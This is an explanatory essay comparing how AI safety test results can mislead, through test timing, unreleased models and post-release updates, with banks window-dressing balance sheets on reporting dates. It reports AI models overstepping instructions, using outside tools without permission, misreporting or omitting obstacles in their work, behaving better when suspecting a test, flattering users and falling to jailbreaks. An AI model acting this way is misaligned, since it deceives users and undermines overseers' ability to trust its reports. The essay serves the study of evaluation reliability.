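Tasks drawn from ordinary work were not written to catch a particular model. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees, removed the last step of each conversation, and had both Astra and Sol produce that step in a simulated workspace. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of Sol's. If the counts are independent, a gap this large would very rarely arise by chance. However, Astra may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test more often. Its reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

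### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its safety standards in internal tests, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than its predecessor. It fell short on staying within the scope of its instructions and on telling users accurately what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission.

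In an interview quoted in Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026), Jain said that a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is less likely to give up too early but more likely to overstep its authority. A developer that trains a model to persist may therefore unintentionally make it less safe, and a test that measures only persistence would not detect this.

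The case is good evidence that developers don't always find a way to publish a pass. OpenAI gave up a planned flagship release shortly before its developer conference. By Jain's account the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests it failed narrowly, and the temptation to retest or switch checkpoints is strongest after a narrow failure. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into several outside systems over the summer, and another incident after releasing a model that had failed its tests would have been very damaging. The decision is therefore weaker evidence about what a developer would do in a year without such incidents.

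OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. Jain had said that the company would investigate the cause of the faults, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted a day after the card, says the company now prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. It also says OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. These accounts don't identify which training changes separated GPT-6.2 from the version that failed.

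Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Communication with the user was also one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets similar scores as a decline.

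These findings compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the last flagship OpenAI had released. The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model, give no scores. From these sources, an outsider can't tell whether GPT-6.2 is far better than GPT-6.1 at reporting its work or just good enough to pass. Nor can they tell whether OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 on new items or repeated the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed. That would be clear if OpenAI stated when it built each test, as it did for two of the Astra tests.

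Test results can also depend on whether the test came before or after a late change to refusals. OpenAI adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw that the models had become easier to jailbreak. Jailbreak scores from before the adjustment would make the released models look less resistant than they are. Usefulness scores from before it could make them look more useful than they are, because a model that refuses more dangerous requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

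A developer that had searched through many versions for the best overall record would probably not have published this model, with its worse reporting and regression on jailbreaks. But it could still have chosen the version that did best on the few tests that decide a release, and a card that covered only that version would not show this.

### Tests and models without a card

OpenAI publishes cards for models it releases, so anyone who studies only cards misses the unreleased ones. GPT-6.1 Astra became known because OpenAI had planned to release it and newspapers reported the cancellation. If OpenAI had cancelled the same model in August under an internal codename, outsiders might never have heard of it. Boston 25 News, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models the company never planned to release.

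The same selection can happen within a card if the developer leaves out repeated runs or a test that went badly. One way to limit the problem is to announce that a test is being retired and report its result one last time, as OpenAI did for two biology tests from the Astra card. Readers can then check whether the tests were dropped just as the scores became unfavorable.

Dates and version names also don't establish a motive. A developer might give testers only three days with a near-final checkpoint because of ordinary scheduling, or because it wants the testing just for show. It would be stronger evidence of gaming if, over several releases, testers got less time with models that had done badly in internal tests. Checking for that would require the internal results and their dates, including those for cancelled models.

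## Measurements after release: model updates and rare failures

Like the invented Heron, real models keep changing after release, often under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year.

Even a setting that users control can affect safety. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a model's safety can change with its mode of answering, and tests this by turning step-by-step reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models without changing their weights. Users' behavior can also change while the system stays the same, as when they copy a newly published jailbreak.

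### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known early measurement, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. These included 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot should decline to answer, the same 100 with a popular jailbreak added, and 1,000 questions on whether a number is prime.

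| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Sensitive questions answered under the jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Prime number questions answered correctly | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's drop from 21 answers to 5 is too large to be chance, while GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 is borderline. Anyone who relied on the March result in June would have expected GPT-4 to answer sensitive questions about four times as often as it did.

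The drop in arithmetic got more attention because many users already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers regularly redo the cheaper training that shapes its answers. The first version of the study had asked only about prime numbers. When the critics tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "not prime".

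Chen and colleagues then added non-primes to their own test, and the drop remained. The two results are compatible because the critics had left out numbers with a factor below 30, and about 95% of the non-primes in Chen and colleagues' range have such a factor. The March version wrote about 640 characters per answer, enough to check whether a number was even. The June version wrote about four, although the prompt asked it to think step by step, so it had mostly stopped working through the problem.

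The programming results support the objection more directly. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% in March.

This objection matters little for a refusal test, which is meant to measure behaviour. It is serious for a test of dangerous ability, because a model may still have the ability after an update lowers its score, and a different prompt may bring it out.

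### Repeated tests on successive models

More recent studies mostly compare models with different names, and they don't find steady improvement. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of which included images, to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers for harm.

| Models | Attack success, older model (with images / text only) | Attack success, newer model (with images / text only) |
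| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 6.7% / 4.3% | 27.4% / 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | under 3% / under 3% | about 19% / about 20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 72% / 63% | 50% / 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 36% / 32% | 35.4% / 33.5% |

These rates don't match the paper's own summary, which gives an overall rise of 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude. In the table, GPT rose by about 21 points and Claude by at least 16. Ford and colleagues also used 17 raters for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, so some of the change may come from the raters. The study is decent evidence that the newer GPT and Claude models, which refused less often, did worse on these prompts, but poor evidence of how much worse.

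*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine pairs of older and newer models in 40 scenarios to see whether an AI agent would break constraints to get a result. Misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four. The two clearest rises, 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were larger than sampling error would explain. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models tended to be safer. Both findings can be true if safety improves over several years but a single upgrade can raise or lower it.

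Testing at only two dates can miss a bad period between them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often models write code that works and how often the code is also secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, the gap was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between. The widening appeared when researchers sampled 50 answers per task, but not when they sampled one.

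The prompts can also go out of date. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to find new attacks on each generation of Google's Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. The study treats the ranking of the three generations as suggestive because it used only three runs per model. Attacks found on older generations worked on Gemma 4 only 1.4% to 2.8% of the time. Retesting Gemma 4 with only the old attacks would therefore have made it look several times safer than the new search did.

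A developer usually publishes a new card for a model with a new name, so an old card is more likely to mislead when the developer updates a model without renaming it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

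The update had generally done well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, though OpenAI was researching related problems.

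The warning came from OpenAI's least formal check, in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and decided to launch, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but made the model more sycophantic when combined. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

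VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Within six days, users had the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a revised system prompt, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

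OpenAI's tests would have missed the fault on any other day too. An outside body that tested GPT-4o once a month would probably have missed the whole episode. OpenAI found out within days because the fault was conspicuous and annoyed people. If an update had made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests, the people who benefited would have had no reason to complain.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems block future launches, and to explain known limitations when it announced an update. The explanation can still come later than the update. OpenAI changed the default GPT-5 model on 3 October 2025 and published the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) 24 days later. By OpenAI's own measure, the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, so the original card understated the model's safety for those 24 days.

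### Forecasting failure rates by simulating use

A developer can also predict how often a model will misbehave in real use, and check the prediction after release. OpenAI researchers described a way to do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
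2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Write fixed grading instructions for each kind, have another AI model grade the replies, and use the resulting failure rate as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

The researchers studied GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively, but publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release.

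After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They write that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. Because these forecasts were registered after release, readers have to take the team's word that nobody looked early, which they don't have to do for the March forecasts.

Some of the April forecasts were very good and others were poor:

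| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

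The method was best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three successive upgrades, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models, correctly predicted 7.

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour more accurately than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, but it was slightly less accurate on average. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories.

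The forecasts were also more often too low (12 of 20) than too high (7), and one was exact to the decimal place reported. The five largest errors were all underestimates, which made GPT-5.4 look safer than it proved to be. The largest was for the false searches, where the real rate was 21 times the forecast. The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT system. They calculate that with a perfect copy of that system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

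The false searches were also the method's main success in finding a new behaviour. They first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found them before that release. This is only one case, and the behaviour is fairly common.

The simulation is also harder to recognize as a test than ordinary tests are, because its prompts come from real conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation was a test, it flagged about 5% of both real and simulated conversations, and at least 98.9% of every set of ordinary tests.

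The forecasts cover one reply at a time, and the ChatGPT sample leaves out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files. Testing models that use tools also requires a simulated environment. In a trial with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a second model imitated the tools' responses. Another model, given a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original code and records of past tool use. Like any test of limited size, the method will also tend to miss very rare harms, such as a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

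### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

For rarer failures, a developer can estimate the chance that each test prompt will cause one. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a jailbreak that fails once may still work once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this chance for every prompt in a test, either by running the prompt many times or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

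Most of the risk usually comes from a few of the worst queries, and a larger sample will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a regular pattern. If only one query in n has a chance of p or more, then for large n

−ln p ≈ C × n^(−α)

where C and α are constants that they estimate from the ten worst queries in the test. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln p shrinks by the same factor.

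Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer from Heron, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives 5.18, so about one query in 10,000 should have a chance of at least 0.56%. Repeating the step gives 3.89, or a chance of about 2% for one query in 100,000. This method gives an estimate of the failure rate, whereas a clean test result would only have set an upper limit.

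To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on Claude models. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

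A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the worst query succeeds 1% of the time, any forecast from 0.1% to 10% counts as accurate. Most of the experiments also measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller trial with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

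The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has the same limitation. It used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst results in the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But the set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, so the two parts were probably much more alike than test queries and a year of public queries would be.

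### Higher scores from an unchanged model

A test of dangerous ability can go out of date even if the model and its users stay the same, because testers learn how to get better performance from the model. Sometimes one line in the prompt makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to count the "happy numbers" in a range, which involves repeatedly squaring and adding digits. It was right 27.0% of the time when asked only for the answer and 83.6% when told to reason step by step.

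Computing budgets have a similar effect. In the AI Security Institute's hacking test, a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59%. If that gain is relative, a model that completed 10 steps of an attack with the smaller budget would complete up to about 16 with the larger one. Performance was still rising at the top budget, so even the higher score is a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI recommends that testers say so in such cases and report the expected cost of each success.

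The software around the model also affects test results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the software condensed earlier work to keep important details available. The AI Security Institute's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that reapplied a jailbreak throughout a long conversation with GPT-5.5. A test with simpler prompts might have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

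More careful testing can also lower a score. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

A low score from an immature test can therefore become outdated. Suppose Heron's testers used 10 million tokens per attempt in September, and a year later the price per token has fallen to a tenth. An attacker can then buy 100 million tokens for the same money. The card's figure is still true for the smaller budget, but it is weak evidence of what the attacker can do with the larger one. If the card gave scores for several budgets, readers could see whether performance was still rising as the budget grew.

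### Telling a flattering date from a changed world

Suppose Heron complied with 1% of dangerous requests in September, according to its card, and with 3% in real use in January. The developer can look for the cause by rerunning earlier versions, as long as it saved their filters and instructions along with the weights.

| What the developer reruns | If the rate is about 1% | If the rate is about 3% |
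| --- | --- | --- |
| The tested snapshot, on new prompts like those in the September test | The card's figure holds for that snapshot | The September result was lucky, or the test conditions helped |
| The tested snapshot, on January's real requests | The system has changed since the test | Users' requests are different from the test prompts |
| The versions in use in August and October, on prompts like those in the September test | The test date was not unusual | Heron was safer around the test than before and after it |

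Only the last comparison could expose a filter that the developer tightened for the test, because the tested snapshot includes the tighter filter and would pass again. The developer might still have had an innocent reason for the change. An outsider would also have to check that the saved versions are the ones the public used.

Most of the studies of successive models can't answer this question, because they compare different models and don't cover the weeks around a test. A higher score with a larger budget shows that testing has improved. It would count against the developer only if its staff were already using the larger budget at the time of the test. New failures after release don't prove that anything has changed either, because by the pattern Jones and colleagues found, a hundred times as many queries will produce worse failures.

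Regular measurements during a release are the closest thing to a direct test of whether the date matters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* includes weekly misbehaviour rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In the median category, the rate varied more within one release than between neighbouring releases, but in the categories with the most variation, it varied more between releases. If the variation within releases is real, the choice of week can matter as much as the choice of model. The researchers caution that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may have affected the rates. Chance probably affected them too, since the GPT-5 sample had only about 14,000 conversations a week (about 200,000 over 14 weeks), and a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear just once or twice in a week.

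Only the developer has these conversations, but outsiders can run a rougher version of the simulation with public ones. The researchers tested this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better. An outsider whose forecast was twice the failure rate in a developer's card would therefore not have good evidence that the card was wrong.

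## Bank reporting dates and the move to averages

Banks have made their accounts look better for reporting dates since the 1800s, according to *How Has Monetary and Regulatory Policy Affected Trading Relationships*, a study of the US repo market. Regulators now hold daily records of much of what banks borrow, so researchers can measure, in dollars, how borrowing on a reporting date differs from borrowing on the days before and after.

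### How a bank shrinks for a day

A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total exposure, and a higher ratio means a safer bank. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses, and exposure is roughly the size of the bank's assets.

The easiest way to raise the ratio for a few days is through repurchase agreements, or repos, which are in effect short loans against collateral. One party sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back at a slightly higher price, often the next day. In an example from *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (Munyan, 2015), a dealer borrows $10 million overnight at 2% a year by selling US Treasury notes worth $10,101,010 and buying them back the next day for $10,000,556.

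Suppose a bank borrows $20 billion through repos from money market funds and lends the same amount through repos to hedge funds. A few days before the quarter ends on 30 June, it lets both sets of loans expire.

| $ billions | Ordinary day | 30 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans and securities | 80 | 80 |
| Repo lending | 20 | 0 |
| Total assets | 100 | 80 |
| Deposits and other debts | 76 | 76 |
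| Repo borrowing | 20 | 0 |
| Capital | 4 | 4 |
| Leverage ratio | 4% | 5% |

In early July the bank starts lending again and the ratio returns to 4%. The reported 5% was accurate on 30 June, but the bank has no more capital than before, and its ratio was 4% for nearly the whole quarter.

### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

Outsiders rarely learn why a bank's balance sheet shrank on a particular date. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, is an exception, because its bankruptcy gave an examiner access to its e-mails. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) describes a type of deal that Lehman called Repo 105.

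In an ordinary repo, the borrower keeps the securities on its balance sheet and records a debt for the cash. In a Repo 105 deal, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and recorded the deal as a sale on the basis of that larger margin. The securities left its balance sheet, and Lehman used the cash to pay off other debts, so its assets and debts both shrank. It then borrowed money to buy the securities back, usually seven to ten days after the deal.

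Lehman published a "net leverage" figure that divided assets by capital, so a lower number looked safer.

| End of quarter | Repo 105 deals | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In papers from Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, an item was usually considered material if it moved Lehman's net leverage ratio by 0.1. Repo 105 moved it by 1.7 to 1.9.

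The volume of these deals rose and fell with the reporting calendar. Lehman had $24.7 billion of them on 30 April 2008, $39.2 billion on 27 May and $50.4 billion on 30 May, the last business day of the quarter. They cost more than ordinary repos, which Lehman could have arranged with the same securities and largely the same lenders, so a need for cash doesn't explain them. One manager who needed another $2 billion off the balance sheet a day before a quarter closed wrote in an e-mail, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." Martin Kelly, who had been Lehman's global financial controller, told Valukas that the deals' only purpose was to shrink the balance sheet.

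Lehman also had an internal rule that the month-end amount should not exceed 120% of that month's daily average. A former financial controller said that this and a related rule were meant to ensure the deals had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas could see no reason for them except to keep the deals "under the radar", and found that Lehman broke the 120% limit at every quarter-end after early 2006. The rule shows that a company can anticipate a comparison between the reporting date and the average, and try to manage both.

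Valukas concluded that the evidence was strong enough to support legal claims, a weaker finding than a court verdict. Few cases of window-dressing have such a complete record, with messages, witness accounts and a repeated pattern of deals that had no other plausible purpose. Nobody outside Lehman could have assembled that record while the bank was in business. Lehman's regulators and the credit rating agencies told Valukas that they hadn't known about the deals.

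### Quarter-end falls in repo borrowing

Munyan used confidential daily records from July 2008 to July 2014 to look for window-dressing across the US tri-party repo market, in which a custodian bank acts as an intermediary between borrower and lender. The borrowers were securities dealers, many of them owned by banks.

American banks had to report both their quarter-end capital ratios and their averages over the quarter, while foreign banks only had to report the quarter-end ratios. If reporting rules drive the behaviour, dealers owned by foreign banks, but not those owned by American banks, should borrow less at the end of a quarter.

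| Home of the dealer's parent bank | Typical borrowing | Change on the last day of a quarter | Change on the last day of other months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $725 billion | −$11 billion | +$7 billion |
| Europe | $856 billion | −$151 billion | None |
| Japan | $43 billion | −$9 billion | None |
| Whole market, including other dealers | $1,749 billion | −$169 billion | +$7 billion |

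At quarter-ends, European dealers cut their borrowing by about 18% and Japanese dealers by about 20%. American dealers' borrowing fell by 1.5%, a change small enough to be chance. European borrowing was below its usual level at all 24 quarter-ends, while American borrowing was above it at 13 and below it at 11. By the first trading day of the new quarter, European dealers had reversed more than half of their cut.

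The evidence suggests that a shortage of cash among lenders did not cause the fall in borrowing at the end of the quarter. Withdrawals from money market funds, which are among the main lenders, were less than a tenth of the fall in repo. The funds ended the quarter with nearly $20 billion that they couldn't invest. Competition for scarce cash would have raised foreign dealers' borrowing costs, but these did not rise. Munyan also compared dealers that borrowed from the same lender, and found that European dealers' borrowing fell by about 14% while American dealers' borrowing hardly changed.

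The fall was also larger at European banks that had more to gain from it. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its dealer borrowed about $755 million less on the last day of the next quarter. American dealers showed no such pattern.

Earlier research had found mild window-dressing among banks in the United States. Munyan repeated one of those studies with data from 2001 to 2013 and found that studying all the banks together had hidden a strong effect in a small group. The link with leverage came from American subsidiaries of foreign banks, which supplied 188 of the 18,306 observations.

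Dealers mostly cut the repos that were easiest to cut. Repos backed by safe, easily sold securities fell by $148 billion, while those backed by riskier ones fell by only $13 billion. The market therefore shrank at quarter-ends but became riskier on average. An AI developer preparing for a test might similarly fix the faults that are quickest to suppress and leave the more dangerous ones.

### Year-end scores for the largest banks

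The most important banks face a similar test once a year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, scores them on how much their failure would damage the financial system. Banks with high scores are called global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and must hold extra capital.

The score combines more than a dozen measures of a bank's size and activity and determines which of five buckets the bank belongs to (ECB, 2023). It uses year-end data. Dropping one bucket lowers a bank's capital requirement by at least half a percentage point, according to SUERF's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, a summary of research published by the Bank for International Settlements. Scores are also relative, so when one bank shrinks, other banks' scores rise, which gives those banks more reason to shrink too.

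Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik published the full study in 2021 under the same title. They estimated quarterly scores for banks in the European Union and found that G-SIBs' scores fell at the end of the year. These banks mainly cut derivatives and lending to and borrowing from other financial firms. The banks under most pressure from capital requirements cut the most. Investment Executive, a trade magazine, quotes the study's conclusion that "a few banks appear to have avoided G-SIB designation altogether in some years". If banks also shrink at the end of other quarters, as Munyan found in the repo market, the quarterly estimates used for comparison were too low, and the study understates the effect.

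Two papers published by the European Central Bank support the same conclusion. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found larger year-end reductions at banks that had more to gain and at those that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. They warn that the reductions may distort banks' rankings as well as lower their scores. Bassi, Behn and colleagues (2024), in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, used records of individual deals in euro repo markets and found that these markets contracted sizeably around reporting dates.

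The banks' lobby groups dispute how much this matters. In its reply to a Basel Committee consultation in 2024, the European Banking Federation used data from four European G-SIBs to estimate that the year-end decrease would take about 7 points, or 2%, off a score of 300. It called the impact "quite limited".

Even if that estimate is right, a small average change can matter when the rules have thresholds. The buckets are 100 points wide, so if scores were spread evenly, a 7-point cut would move about 7% of banks into a lower bucket and leave the rest in the same bucket. Banks just above a threshold have the strongest reason to make larger cuts, and a sample of four may not include any of these banks.

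Another objection is that financial markets are quiet at the end of December anyway. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, a Basel Committee working paper (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), aimed to separate window-dressing from other causes. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the Committee says it now has evidence against the seasonal explanation. The European Banking Federation replied that the analysis was not yet conclusive.

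### Averages, month-ends and peaks

The bank in the first example would report very different results under different reporting rules. Suppose the quarter has 90 days and the bank drops its $20 billion of repos for five days, including the reporting date. It could also do this at the end of every month. The table shows its $4 billion of capital divided by each measure of exposure.

| Measure of exposure | Leverage ratio if the bank shrinks once | Leverage ratio if it shrinks every month-end |
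| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at the end of the quarter | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| Average of three month-ends | 4.29% | 5.00% |
| Daily average | 4.04% | 4.14% |
| Highest value in the quarter | 4.00% | 4.00% |

Averaging month-end figures helps only if the bank keeps shrinking just once a quarter. Munyan warned in 2015 that such a rule would probably lead banks to shrink more often, and recommended daily averages for all capital requirements. Under a daily average, a bank can raise its ratio substantially only by staying small for much of the quarter, which actually reduces its risk.

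A rule based on peak exposure would remove any benefit from shrinking on a particular date. But it would also penalise a bank for one unusual day, such as when a client's very large payment passes through its accounts. A supervisor could instead publish the peak beside the average, which would show how far exposure rose without tying the bank's capital requirement to one day.

Publishing the average beside the quarter-end value also lets readers measure window-dressing by the gap between the two. In the example, the quarter-end exposure is $80 billion and the daily average is about $98.9 billion. Researchers have used this gap to study American banks. A single large gap could have an innocent cause, such as a real sale of assets in the last week, but a gap that opens every quarter and closes soon afterwards is much harder to explain that way.

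In 2019, the Basel Committee revised its disclosure standard to have banks publish a leverage ratio based on the daily average of their repo and similar assets, alongside the one based on quarter-end values. This makes window-dressing visible, but the minimum requirement still applies to the quarter-end ratio, so window-dressing can still help banks meet it.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee went further and proposed that banks calculate their G-SIB scores from averages over the year. Its consultation paper, *Global systemically important banks* (2024), calls window-dressing "unacceptable". The Committee considered averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end values and saw benefits in making daily averages the default, with possible exceptions for data that are hard to collect so often. The consultation closed on 7 June 2024.

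Banks objected mainly to the cost. The European Banking Federation thought the burden was disproportionate to the small change in scores. WSBI (2024), which represents savings banks, pointed out that some measures are hard to value at high frequency. The Financial Services Forum (2024), a lobby group for the largest American banks, argued that frequent averaging would bring "no marginal benefit" in measuring or reducing risk. It also cited a finding that window-dressing appeared in only one of 13 measures and in three of the six years from 2016 to 2021.

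Some assets are difficult to value every day, which is a good reason for exceptions, as the Committee had acknowledged. UK Finance, the British banks' association, suggested averaging the quarter-end values that banks already report. That would take little extra work, but if banks shrink at the end of every quarter, the average of the four values would understate their usual size.

### Whether averaging changes behaviour

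Munyan's comparison of American and foreign dealers is the main evidence that averaging works. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports a similar pattern, in which banks from the euro area and Switzerland withdrew from tri-party repo around quarter-ends while banks from elsewhere changed little.

Neither comparison follows the same banks before and after a rule change, so other differences between countries could explain part of the gap. Japanese banks are a useful check because they too could report only quarter-end values. Munyan found that their dealers cut borrowing by about a fifth, but the New York Fed's economists were surprised to see little change at Japanese banks. The amounts are small, and the blog's chart combines Japanese banks with others, which may have hidden the fall.

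According to a Federal Reserve (2025) note on money markets, window-dressing seems to have begun before the leverage ratio rule that people often blame for it, and similar behaviour appears at many month-ends. European banks calculate the leverage ratio from quarter-end positions, so the rule can't explain the behaviour at other month-ends. The Federal Reserve suggests that several regulations probably contribute. Changing one reporting rule to a daily average might therefore reduce window-dressing without ending it.

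### What the length of a loan reveals

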